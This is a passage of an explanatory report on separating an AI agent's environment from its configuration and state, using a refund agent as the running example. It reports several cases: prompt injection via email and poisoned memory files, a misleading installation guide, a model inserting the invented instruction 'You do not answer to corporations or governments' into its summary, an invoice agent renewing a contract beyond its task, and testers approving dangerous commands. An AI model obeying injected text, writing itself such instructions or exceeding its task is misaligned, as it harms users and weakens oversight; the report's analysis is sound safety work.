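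The formula also fits the car that had to slow down in the rain. If its configuration is a fixed speed of 60 kilometres an hour, its domain is dry roads. At 40, its domain also includes roads with any amount of rain. The delegates who wanted speed inside the ODD were in effect using "ODD" to mean the whole set of acceptable pairs of speed and road conditions, while $D(c)$ is the set of road conditions that are acceptable at a chosen speed.

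Real environments have many more variables than one fraud rate, and people rarely agree so exactly about what is acceptable. The formula doesn't make a domain any easier to find, but it shows what sort of thing the manager should look for, and that a list of tools and limits is the configuration $c$ rather than the domain $D(c)$.

### Is it a category mistake?

If the manager answers a question about $D(c)$ with $c$, this may look like a category error. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake", and in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he made it his main charge against the view that mind and body are separate things. In one of his examples, retold in Wikipedia's *Category mistake*, a child watches a division of soldiers march past. Somebody points out the battalions, batteries and squadrons, and the child asks when the division is going to appear. In another, a foreigner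 at a cricket match has seen the bowlers, batsmen and fielders and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit.

Nothing is missing in either story. The child has seen the entire division, and seeing another battalion would not help. But the manager's page leaves out the customers, the couriers and the payment service, which the manager could easily add, so the problem there looks much more like an omission.

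Philosophers since Ryle have mostly studied category mistakes as a kind of odd sentence, such as "The number two is blue" or Ryle's own "Saturday is in bed". Magidor (2025) surveys their work in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* and finds no satisfactory definition of the term. Philosophers also disagree about what is wrong with these sentences. The most popular view is that they are grammatical but meaningless, which Quine dismissed as "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Others think they are meaningful but neither true nor false, or that they are false in a way that makes them pointless to utter. Another view is that they presuppose something false. "The number two is blue", for example, presupposes that the number two has a colour.

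The negation of a category mistake is usually as odd as the original. "The number two isn't green" is no improvement on "The number two is green". By this test, the claim about the refund agent that "The agent's domain includes a $100 refund limit" is fairly clearly not a category mistake, though it may be wrong. Its negation, "The agent's domain does not include a $100 refund limit", is an ordinary sentence that anyone who wants the domain to be external would say. "The refund limit writes mostly in English" is a real category mistake, and its negation is just as odd.

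Whether a sentence sounds like a category mistake also depends on context. Magidor gives the example "The priest is pregnant", which sounds like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, but like news to people who know that some are women. On one version of the presupposition view, the difference depends on what the people in the conversation take for granted. This fits the United Nations debate over a car's maximum speed fairly well. Each side was applying its own definition of an ODD, so accusing the other of a category error would only have repeated the disagreement.

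Any support the formula gives the charge depends on how the formula defines a domain. Since $D(c)$ contains only environments, writing $c \in D(c)$ puts a configuration where only an environment can go. Bertrand Russell, who influenced Ryle, used restrictions of this kind to rule out formulas in which a set is a member of itself, and so avoided some famous paradoxes. But someone could instead define the domain as the set of acceptable pairs, each with a place for the refund limit, without breaking any rule.

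So the manager's page is better described as having an omission and a misleading title. The same page would be fine under the heading "Configuration". A reader of the page may come closer to the confusion Ryle had in mind. Suppose the shop loses $3,000 in a week and somebody asks whether the agent was operating inside its domain. An engineer who says yes because every refund was within the limit is answering a question about the week's customers with a fact about the agent.

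### The case for counting every precondition

There is also a good argument for including configuration in the domain. A person about to switch on a system wants to know whether it is safe to use now. This depends on all of its preconditions, and a user who has to consult two lists may well forget one of them. A failed radar is just as dangerous even though it is part of the car. The SAE phrase "operating conditions" is broad enough to include such facts. China's definition of ODD is not, which is why China needed the wider ODC.

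Computer scientists have long used "precondition" in this inclusive way. In Floyd-Hoare logic, a method for proving that programs are correct, the precondition of a command can concern the program's own state as well as its inputs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* takes a partly similar approach. It keeps the agent's tools out of the ODD but includes authorisation rules, restricted roles and privacy constraints. This extends the vehicle concept to agents that work inside institutions, where rules can restrict an agent as effectively as physical barriers.

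Jackson's account poses a problem for anyone who wants a domain to include only the environment. He holds that the line between machine and environment depends on what people are building. For the developers of an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls a computer's resources, all the other programs on that computer are part of the environment. The contents of a domain limited to the environment can therefore change depending on what is being built. On this view, it would be simpler to list everything that has to be true, regardless of which side of the line it is on.

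These arguments make a reasonable case for the wider use of "domain", and nothing in Jackson or in the theory of contracts shows that it is wrong. A standards body can define the word as it likes. Under the wider definition, the manager can list configuration such as the refund limit, but a page with only the limit is still incomplete, because a domain that includes every precondition for safe use also includes the honesty of the customers.

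There is also a reason to mark which preconditions come from configuration and which from the environment. Jackson and Zave describe facts about the environment separately from wishes about what the machine will bring about, partly because a wish becomes a fact once the system works, and they don't want to rewrite the description then. With an agent, people also have to check the two kinds of precondition in different ways. The $100 limit holds because the manager set it, and anyone with access to the settings can confirm it in a minute. To find out what share of the messages is fraudulent, somebody has to take a few hundred old requests, call the couriers and inspect the returned goods, and the answer may be different in January.

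## Are an agent's tools part of the agent or part of its environment?

So far, this report has counted the three tools on the shop manager's page as part of the refund agent's configuration, because the manager selects them in the settings. But the refund tool does nothing unless a payment service responds, and the inbox tool is useful only because strangers write to the shop. Researchers disagree about whether tools belong to the agent or its environment, and some well-known work puts them in the environment.

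The answer affects what people check. Suppose the payment company changes its software so that refunds take two days to confirm. If the refund tool is part of the agent, the agent has changed and somebody should test it again. If the tool is part of the environment, the agent is unchanged but may now be outside its domain.

### Two textbook answers

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Designers begin by describing the task's performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors (PEAS). For an automated taxi, the environment is the roads, other traffic, pedestrians and customers. The steering and brakes are actuators, and the cameras are sensors. Similarly, the shop's customers and payment service would be part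 of the environment, the refund tool would be an actuator, and the tools for reading email and looking up orders would be sensors.

Although this seems to separate tools from the environment, Russell and Norvig call all four headings together the "task environment", the problem the agent has to solve. They also define an agent as a program plus an architecture, which is the computing device with its sensors and actuators. The taxi's brakes are therefore part of both the agent and its task environment. The two descriptions are consistent, because a programmer writing software for a particular car must take its brakes as given, but either side of the argument could cite the chapter.

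Equipment failures make it even harder to separate an agent's tools from its environment. The chapter classes taxi driving as stochastic, which means that the current state and the agent's action do not fully determine the environment's next state. This is partly because traffic is unpredictable and partly because tyres blow out and engines seize up. The chapter therefore lists the engine's controls under a separate heading from the environment, but treats engine failure as uncertainty in the environment.

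In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book about agents that learn from numerical rewards, Sutton and Barto (2018) usually count even a robot's motors and sensors as part of its environment. They treat a person's muscles and skeleton the same way. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment as everything else. As a general rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it. The calculation of the reward is also outside the agent, even if it happens inside the robot, because it defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control rather than its knowledge, since an agent can understand something without controlling it, much as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

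By this rule, the refund tool is in the environment. The model can call the tool and fill in an amount, but it can't rewrite the tool's code or make the bank accept the request. *Agents and Environments*, a section of another textbook, similarly separates a command from its result. An agent may issue a command to buy 12 rolls of paper at $2.10 and not get them, because the message got lost, the shop had run out or the price had changed.

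Under this rule, if the model is the agent, most of the refund agent's configuration is in its environment too, because the model cannot change its $100 limit or its instructions. This makes sense for a model in the middle of a task, which has to work within the limit just as it has to work with the bank. It is awkward for the manager, who can change the limit but not the bank. Applying the same test to the manager puts the limit in the configuration and the bank in the environment. This version is more useful for a written domain, since the manager is the one claiming where the agent can work.

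Sutton and Barto do not insist on one boundary between agent and environment. A complicated robot may contain several agents, and a high-level agent's decisions can be part of the situation a lower-level agent faces. In one exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are movements of the pedals and steering wheel, forces where the tyres meet the road, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. They leave the reader to decide whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free.

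### Tools in simulated worlds

Researchers who train language models as agents often build the tools and the world together. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, represent an environment as a database $\mathcal{D}$ and treat every function call as an operation on it:

$$\text{API}(f, \alpha) \equiv \text{op}(f)(\alpha; \mathcal{D}), \qquad \text{op}(f) \in \{\text{read}, \text{write}\}$$

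Here $f$ is the function and $\alpha$ is the set of arguments the agent supplies. Looking up an order is a read, which leaves the database unchanged. Issuing a refund is a write, which might change an entry from "paid" to "refunded". The tool's response is the result of the operation.

The team began with the tools, collecting more than 30,000 APIs, which are interfaces that let one program use another, and linking those with similar parameters. A clustering algorithm divided the linked APIs into over 1,000 groups, which the researchers call domains. For each domain, they generated a database structure from the tools' parameters and wrote the tools as code that reads and changes the database. A simulated user then gave the agent tasks. The team kept a conversation as training material only if the database ended in the right state. If a task only required reading the database, its final state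 could not show whether the agent had succeeded, so the team kept the conversation only if the agent had made exactly the right calls.

The training also marks a boundary between the agent and its environment. Fang and colleagues train the model to produce its own tool calls and replies, but not the tools' results or the user's messages, which it only reads. The tools' results are therefore on the same side of that boundary as the user. The method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 26.3 to 55.3 on the telecoms part of a customer-service benchmark, but only from 58 to 60 on the airline part.

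It is reasonable to call all of this an environment, because the researchers made both the tools and the database to train something else. But they derived the database from the tools, so it has no place for a fact that no tool's parameters mention, such as whether a vase was already broken when it arrived. A "domain" in this sense is little more than a list of tools with a matching database. A real shop's environment can't be derived from the agent's tools, because its customers and couriers were there before anybody chose them.

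### Affordances

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, defines "affordances" as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" available to an AI system, such as internet access. By this definition, affordances are part of the environment, but people control which ones a system has through decisions about deployment, training, guardrails and security. A payment service exists whether or not the refund agent can use it, and it becomes an affordance when the shop connects the agent to it.

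Sharkey and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use this idea to distinguish a system's absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances at all. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances it can obtain from its present position. For example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator. A list of its tools would include the browser but not the calculator. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever somebody proposes to expand a system's affordances, even if the model stays the same.

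Their "system" includes the model, the prompts and any retrieval database, which is a store of text that the system searches for relevant passages. Counting the database as part of the system makes sense when the shop's staff write its contents, such as a copy of the returns policy. It makes less sense for a database of past emails, since customers wrote most of the text and new messages arrive every day.

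### Boundaries that depend on the observer

There may be no single correct answer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent can only be judged after making certain choices, which they call a reference frame. Four common conditions for agency are having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting one's behaviour to reach it, and they argue that each depends on a choice by the observer. For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick could count as part of the person or part of their surroundings, depending on the activity.

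The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues say that a formal proof is still to come. They also acknowledge that the boundary may be different in kind from the other conditions, because drawing it amounts to choosing which system to talk about. This seems right for software agents. Two people could agree on every fact, yet one might say that tools are outside "the agent", meaning the model, while the other says they are inside, meaning the whole product the shop has installed.

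Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change the results of an analysis even when the problem stays equivalent. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers learning systems that process their observations before using them. Whether researchers treat this step as part of the agent or part of the environment affects basic quantities such as the value function, which gives the reward an agent can expect from each state. It can also affect theoretical guarantees about the system's performance. For one learning algorithm, the paper gives an analysis whose assumptions and guarantees stay the same wherever the boundary is drawn.

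Suppose a shop's agent makes 1,000 correct refund requests and the refund tool loses 30 of them. The agent made no errors if the tool is part of its environment, but it failed 3% of the time if the tool is part of the agent. Either way, 30 customers are waiting for their money. A requirement that 98% of these customers receive their refunds means the same thing under either boundary, whereas a limit on "agent errors" means little until somebody states what the agent includes.

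Abel and colleagues don't settle how to choose a frame, though they mention usefulness as one possible principle. For the manager, a useful boundary would separate what the shop can set from what it has to find out.

### The grant, the interface and the system behind it

Such a boundary runs through the middle of a tool. Much of the disagreement goes away if people divide each tool into three parts:

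- The grant is the deployer's decision to let the agent use the tool, with a particular account and particular limits. It is configuration.
- The interface is what the model sees and fills in, which includes the tool's name, description, arguments, results and error messages. Whether it is configuration or environment depends on who builds it and who can change it.
- The system behind the tool is the target system, such as the payment service. It is part of the environment, as are the people who use it.

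The older answers then seem to conflict less. The actuators and sensors in PEAS correspond roughly to interfaces. Sutton and Barto's rule puts both the interface and the system behind it outside the model, and the simulated worlds of Fang and colleagues also include both. An affordance is a system that a grant has made available.

Suppose the shop's own developers wrote the tool for reading email. The grant lets the agent read the support inbox but not send messages or open anyone else's mail. The interface returns the 50 newest messages as plain text, without attachments. The developers can change this in an afternoon, so it is configuration. The mailbox behind the tool is part of the environment, and so are the people who write to it.

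Whether 50 messages are enough depends on the environment. On an average day, when 200 messages arrive, an agent that checks the inbox every four hours will have about 33 new ones to read at each check. In early January, when 600 arrive a day, it will have about 100 and miss half of them. The missing attachments could matter all year, because the agent couldn't see a customer's photograph of a broken vase even if it was in the mailbox.

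Suppose the shop adds a parcel-tracking tool that a courier company runs on its own server. One line in the shop's settings gives the agent access, but the courier controls the interface and can change it without notice and without altering those settings. For instance, the courier might start using "delivered" for parcels left on a doorstep as well as those handed to a person. It might also reword the tool's description, which goes into the model's context and could therefore change how the agent behaves.

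For this shop, the interface belongs with the environment, along with a note that the courier can change it. If the courier allows it, the shop could run its own copy of the server's software at a fixed version, which would make the interface part of the configuration. Otherwise, the harness could compare the description with a saved copy before each session and stop if they differ. The interface would still be part of the environment, but the shop would notice changes to its wording, though not a new meaning given to an existing word. Neither measure would help if a driver marked parcels as delivered while they were still in the van.

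Some cases are hard to classify. If the shop rents its agent from another company, the harness is configuration for that company but may be beyond the shop's control. An agent that can edit its own settings or write its own tools is harder still to classify, because even the grant may change after the manager sets it. The division works only if the document specifies whose choices count as configuration.

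### An experiment that changed only the interface

Experimental evidence supports treating the interface as a separate category. *Callability Is Not Operability* formally models a backend separately from what its interface discloses, and tests what happens when only the interface changes.

The problem it addresses can arise after a perfectly valid call. Suppose the refund agent sends a request and gets a timeout. Either the payment went through and the reply was lost, or nothing happened. Call these two histories $h$ and $h'$. The interface creates what the paper calls operational ambiguity if

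$$\Gamma_{\mathcal{I}}(h) = \Gamma_{\mathcal{I}}(h') \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{A}^{\text{safe}}(h) \cap \mathcal{A}^{\text{safe}}(h') = \varnothing$$

The first condition is that the agent observes the same thing in both cases. The second is that no next action is safe in both. Retrying after $h$ would pay the customer twice, while giving up after $h'$ would leave the customer unpaid. A better model might guess more accurately which case had occurred, but it could not guarantee the right action.

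The people who build the interface can handle the ambiguity in two ways. They can let the agent find out what happened, for example by checking the refund's status. Or they can make the request idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. If every request has its own identifier and the payment service ignores repeats, the agent can safely try again without knowing whether the first attempt worked.

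Each comparison in the experiment varied only the interface and kept the task, backend, starting state, injected failure, controlling software, language model and budget the same. A stronger interface could disclose more, or offer better ways of recovering or avoiding repeated effects, but it could not add a business function or do the task for the agent. The software caused failures at fixed points in the backend's operation, such as after a payment but before the reply. It then scored the outcome from the backend's final state, not from the agent's own report. Refusing to act counted as correct when the task called for it.

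The main results pool three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) on six kinds of task. Each comparison used 72 matched pairs of runs, except the one on false reports, which used 144.

| What the stronger interface added | Situation | Difference it made (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Full details of tools only when needed | Catalogues of 10 to 1,000 tools | 4,013 fewer tokens of tool text (1,976 to 6,231) |
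| A way to resume an operation | Temporary interruption | 100 points more recoveries |
| A record that survives a crash | Loss of the running program's memory | 100 points more recoveries |
| Protection against repeated effects | Reply lost after the action succeeded | 56.9 points fewer duplicates (37.5 to 76.4) |
| Checks before a change takes effect | Out-of-date information or altered permissions | 50.0 points fewer unsafe changes (30.6 to 68.1) |
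| Evidence of the final state | Reply that misreports the outcome | 27.8 points fewer false reports by the agent (18.1 to 37.5) |

Showing fewer tools at once did not make the right one harder to find. Recall was 1.4 percentage points higher, and the limit set in advance allowed a loss of up to 10 points. The same pattern for safety appeared in a smaller test with a persistent database, where the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe changes and the stronger ones produced none.

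The two 100-point differences are less surprising than they look, because the experiment interrupted the runs and then removed the feature designed for continuing them. *Callability Is Not Operability* presents its figures as effects when a failure occurs, not as estimates of how often failures happen in real deployments. Most of the worlds were also synthetic, with few tasks.

Some of the effects depended on the model. Evidence of the final state reduced false reports by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek but made no difference for GPT, whose reports of success were already cautious. Protection against duplicates also helped GPT less than the others. The recovery results were the same for all three models.

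The grant and the backend's business functions were the same within each pair, so neither can explain these differences. If the manager wrote only "refund tool, up to $100" and "payment service, sometimes times out", the description would fit both a tool that can safely retry and one that might pay twice.

### Tool descriptions that mention the world

A tool's description may contain facts about its environment. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a program called a server offers tools to a model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes these tools as a way for models to interact with external systems, for example by querying a database. Each tool has a name and a description of the input it accepts.

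A blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains four yes-or-no annotations that a server's developer can add to a tool. Three describe the tool's operation: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, and whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. The fourth, openWorldHint, describes the tool's reach. It is true if the tool deals with an "open world of external entities" and false if its domain is closed. If the developer omits the annotations, they default to the worst case, which includes an open world.

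If a tool's openWorldHint is true, a program might check the tool's output for untrusted content. But the correct value can depend on where the tool is deployed. Model Context Protocol points out that "external" may mean outside a company's network in one place and outside a single computer in another. An email tool might have a fairly closed world if its mailbox accepts messages only from colleagues, but the same code would have an open one if it handled the shop's public support address. The developer who sets the annotation may not know which kind of mailbox the tool will serve.

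The annotations are also only hints. A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so programs are supposed to distrust annotations from untrusted servers. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a program could use information it knew it couldn't trust. A working group is considering whether tools should attach annotations to individual results, and whether to determine some annotations while the agent runs. Either change could help when an inbox contains both a colleague's note and a stranger's message.

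Even an accurate annotation describes only one tool, but a tool's risk can depend on the other tools in the session. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a tool for searching email. If the agent can also read private records and send messages, a stranger's email might trick it into leaking those records. The risk comes from both the combination of tools the agent has been given and an environment in which strangers can write to it.

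In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein sorts the tools partly by what they do (read, reason or act) and partly by whether they give access to a constrained or an unconstrained environment. For example, a tool that transfers one cryptocurrency is classed as constrained, and one that controls a web browser as unconstrained. Stein calls this second distinction "a property of the environment an MCP server provides access to", and gives every tool on a server the same label.

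The kind of environment was harder to classify reliably than what a tool did. A language model assigned the labels, and human experts agreed with it 72% of the time on the environment, compared with 81% on the tool's function. One reason may be that a tool's description usually makes its function clear, but its reach has to be inferred.

Tools for unconstrained environments made up only 14% of all tools but 45% of downloads over the whole period, and their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%. The share for tools that act, rather than read or reason, rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads measure use imperfectly because they count installations, not calls. The figures also cover only 3,854 of the servers. Stein collected each server's description just once, so the data do not show how often operators change their tools.

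The study also found that official servers for narrow tools come from the companies that own the systems behind them, as when a payment company publishes a tool for its own service. The company that builds a general tool, such as Microsoft's for web browsing, does not own the sites that agents visit. Stein notes that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear set of uses and risks, whereas a browser can download either a file the agent needs or malware. If general tools keep spreading, Stein expects lists of tools to become less informative about the sectors in which people use agents.

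## Which features of an agent's deployment belong to its environment?

The shop manager can more easily classify the refund agent's three tools by dividing each into the permission to use it, its interface and the system behind it. The manager still has to classify everything else in the deployment, including the customers' motives, the notes the agent keeps and the staff member who approves large refunds. Some of these are hard to classify, so it helps to ask the same questions about each.

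### Three tests

- Removal: would the fact remain if the manager removed the agent? Suppose the manager uninstalls it tonight, along with its settings and files. What is still true tomorrow?
- Settings: can the manager settle the fact by editing the agent's settings, or does somebody have to observe it?
- Drift: could the fact change while the settings stay the same?

The share of customers who lie belongs to the environment by all three tests. It would be the same tomorrow if the agent were removed, nobody can set it to 2% by changing a setting, and it may rise in January. The $100 refund limit is configuration by the same tests.

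The removal test comes from Jackson and Zave, and the settings test from Sutton and Barto's rule about control. The drift test goes further than the settings test because it also catches facts that the manager can choose today but somebody else can change tomorrow. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard way for banks to describe their agents. They warn that a change in an agent's model, tools or surroundings can put it outside its bounds without any decision by the bank.

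Some facts belong to an agent's state rather than to its environment or configuration. For example, notes the agent saves about its work are not part of its environment, because they disappear when the manager uninstalls it. They are not configuration either, because the manager did not set them and has to read them to know what they contain. China's national standard similarly puts a car's failed radar under the state of the vehicle.

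| | Remains without the agent? | Settled in the agent's settings? | Can change under the same settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Configuration | No | Yes | No |
| State of the agent | No | No | Yes |

Only the agent's own settings count as configuration. The shop can also change the agent's environment, for instance by hiring staff or switching payment companies, but the new staff and company are still part of the environment.

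### Target systems

The refund agent's main target system is the payment service. The service's records show which customers have already had a refund, and the service cannot reverse a refund. Both facts would still be true if the manager uninstalled the agent. The payment company could introduce a way to reverse refunds next month, and the agent's settings would stay the same.

Reversibility belongs to the environment, although people often list it with an agent's permissions, because how hard an action is to undo depends on the system it acts on. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to undo. Drafting an email for a person is fully reversible, blocking a bank card is partially reversible, and moving funds is irreversible. These classes are a sensible guide to what an agent should be allowed to do, and a list of allowed actions is configuration.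 But the environment can change how reversible an allowed action is. One of the partially reversible actions is a trade that can still be cancelled for a while. If the exchange cut that period from an hour to a minute, the trade would be much harder to undo, even though the agent's permissions had not changed.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, points out that reading sensitive data may leave a system unchanged yet lead to a disclosure that may be impossible to undo.

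The agent's credential, such as its login key for the payment service, is configuration because the manager chooses it. Whether the payment service still accepts that key is part of the environment. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent's task may not cancel an access token that another service has already received, so a token could still work the day after the manager uninstalled the agent.

Having a key doesn't determine what the agent is supposed to do with it. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which is outside its task. The task is also configuration, so the manager should record it alongside the key.

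The manager can also choose which target system the agent uses. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent in an isolated test environment with read-only access, which poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for the live system. A setting may determine which system the agent uses, but the contents of either system still belong to the environment, because choosing a system does not determine what it contains.

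Some permissions depend on environmental facts. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) describes systems that decide each request by checking rules against attributes of the person asking, the object they want to use, the operation and, in some cases, "environment conditions". One example rule lets nurse practitioners in a cardiology department view the records of heart patients. When an attribute's value changes, the decision can change even if nobody has edited the rule.

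If the shop allows refunds only on orders from the past 60 days, an order that qualifies on Monday may not qualify on Tuesday. The rule is part of the configuration, and the order's age is part of the environment. Hu and colleagues use "environment" more narrowly because they count the object separately, whereas here the refund agent's environment includes both the order and the conditions around it.

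### Counterparties

A customer's identity and motives belong to the agent's environment. A customer who wants a refund for an intact vase would still want it if a clerk answered the email instead of the agent, and no change to the agent's settings can make that customer honest.

The manager can have the agent read messages only from a list of accepted senders, such as the addresses that appear on an order. This list is configuration. It changes which messages reach the agent, but not who sent them or why. If a thief takes over a customer's email account, a different person is writing from an accepted address even though the list hasn't changed.

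Another company's agent is also a counterparty. If the courier starts using an agent to answer questions about lost parcels, the courier decides what that agent may do. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, argue that when agents belong to different parties, no party can rely on the others' safeguards.

The researchers studied this in a simulated town whose agents could steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings. In one study, the agents belonged to three organisations, and a central host run by one of the organisations checked every action against the rules. When the host was honest, there were no crimes. When the organisation running it cheated, the host let through 71 crimes by that organisation's agents. It also confirmed none of the 42 complaints against those agents, but confirmed all 55 of the organisation's false reports about innocent agents.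 When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in 10 runs. The researchers helped design the system behind the shared record, although they registered the studies in advance and published their data.

A shop could face a similar problem if it sold through an online marketplace that enforced rules between buyers' and sellers' agents. Even if the manager listed those rules as a safeguard, whether the marketplace applies them honestly is a fact about the environment that the shop would have to find out.

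### Content sources

Permission to browse the web is part of an agent's configuration, while the text on a web page is part of its environment. The distinction matters particularly for language models because they can treat text they read as instructions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of a stranger who emails an assistant and asks it to forward its owner's password-reset messages. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text.

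It is useful to know who can write to a content source. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) sorts an email agent's sources this way. It trusts contacts and drafts, which the email program manages internally, but not received emails and attachments, which outsiders can write. The shop keeps the refund agent's order records, but an order may include a delivery note that the customer typed, so the manager may have to sort the fields of a record separately.

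Content can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds an attacker's guide, which looks ordinary, but following it installs malicious software. The user told the agent to follow the guide, so the attacker doesn't need to address the agent. A forged courier receipt could mislead the refund agent in much the same way.

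Security researchers often sort an agent's surroundings by trust. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) calls outside content providers untrustworthy because they operate beyond the user's direct control. Under the settings test, that lack of control makes something part of the environment, but it does not always make it untrustworthy. For example, the shop doesn't control the payment company's records but usually has good reason to believe them. A document that equated "environment" with "untrusted" would leave out most of the ordinary facts the agent depends on.

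### Requests, sensitive data and busy periods

A customer's request for a refund is part of the agent's environment, even though it looks like an instruction. Customers would still ask for refunds if the shop had no agent, and the manager can't set what they ask for. The agent's instructions, such as the manager's standing instruction to handle refunds, are configuration.

Researchers disagree about how much to trust users' requests. *What Guides the Agent?* assumes that users are trustworthy. *AgentKernel* (2026) groups users' instructions with web pages, tool outputs and other agents in an "input world" that is untrusted by default. The second assumption suits the shop better, because anyone with an email address can send the refund agent a request.

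A request can also fall outside an agent's domain. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a market research agent, which should refuse to act on margin calls, a broker's demands for more money to cover an investor's losses. The rule that it should refuse is part of the agent's configuration, while the arrival of such a request is part of its environment.

Whether sensitive data is "within reach" depends on both the environment and a setting. Customers email card numbers and medical reasons for returning goods, whether an agent or a clerk reads the messages. Permission to read the inbox puts this information within the agent's reach. The inbox could contain nothing very sensitive in March and a photograph of somebody's passport in April, with no change to the permission. The manager should therefore record both what the agent may read and what people tend to send.

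Load and time of day are mostly part of the environment. The shop gets 600 messages a day in early January with or without an agent. The hours the agent runs and the number of messages it reads at a time are configuration.

However, an agent can create some of the load itself. If it retries a failed refund every second, part of the payment service's traffic will stop when the manager uninstalls the agent. A manager measuring how busy the service is would need to separate the agent's traffic from everyone else's. OpenAI includes repeated actions that disrupt a service in its list of failures to test for.

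### Outages, memory and model versions

Whether an outage belongs to the environment depends on what has failed. If the payment service is down, a clerk couldn't issue refunds either, so the outage is environmental. If the shop's own email tool has crashed, the fault disappears when the manager removes the agent and its tools. No setting guarantees that the tool works, so the crash belongs to the agent's state, like the failed radar. Customers wait in both cases, but only the payment outage is a condition that the agent's domain might include or exclude.

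An agent's memory is also part of its state. *AgentKernel* places it inside a protected "agent core" with the part that reasons, but the memory's contents may come from outside. *ASTELD* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an agent that can work with private files on its user's device. An attacker's text in an email or on a web page can lead OpenClaw to change its own memory files, so that harmful behaviour survives a restart.

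A memory can also contain instructions that no outsider wrote. Willison describes a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a model in training summarised its work to make room for more text. It added invented instructions to the summary, including "You do not answer to corporations or governments". The model then carried on with its task, and OpenAI saw no difference in its behaviour. A later summary left the instructions out.

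The refund agent might save a note that a customer has claimed refunds for three broken vases. The claims happened in the environment, the note is part of the agent's state, and the setting that lets the agent keep notes is configuration. A manager who read only the settings wouldn't know the note existed. Because the note could be wrong, the manager might not know from reading it whether the claims had happened.

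The model version is configuration if the manager chooses a particular version and the supplier keeps it fixed. If the manager instead chooses a name that always refers to the supplier's latest version, the model can change while the setting stays the same. The version actually running is then part of the agent's state, and somebody has to check it. Although another company makes the change, the version belongs to the agent and not its environment, because removing the agent would remove it too. Hsu and colleagues count the model and its version as part of a deployment's identity. In one of their examples, a bank suspends its description of an agent when the supplier releases a new version, and has to test the agent again.

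### Approvers, other agents and spending limits

The rule that staff must approve refunds over $100 is part of the agent's configuration, but how carefully they check each refund is part of its environment. The staff would still work there without the agent, no setting can make them pay attention, and their attention may fade even if the rule stays the same.

In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked them for permission before acting. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. A document stating that a person approves each action would have been true for every tester, but readers would have learned very little from it about what the testers would let the agent do.

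Hsu and colleagues therefore want to classify agents by their approval logs as well as their configuration. If reviewers consistently approve proposals by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its configuration suggests. Evidence of reflexive approval includes how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Testers can also insert proposals that contain mistakes to see whether reviewers notice, and block those proposals before they take effect.

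Vehicle standards are less likely to include a person in the domain, and China's wider ODC lists the vehicle's occupants under a separate heading. By these tests an approver is part of the environment, but a separate heading for approvers is a good idea because the manager can train them or send them fewer requests, and can't do either with customers.

Other agents from the same shop are harder to classify. Suppose a second agent manages the stock and writes notes on orders. It is part of the refund agent's environment, because it would remain if the manager removed the refund agent, and the refund agent's settings do not control it. But the manager can change the stock agent's settings too. If the manager makes one claim about both agents as a single system, both sets of settings are configuration.

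The choice matters because agents can do things together that none of them may do alone. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, another that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it. A separate description of each might look harmless. Hsu and colleagues recommend that a description of agents working together cover all their domains and the channel through which they exchange messages, tasks and credentials. For agents that pass work to each other, this seems better than treating each one as part of the others' environment.

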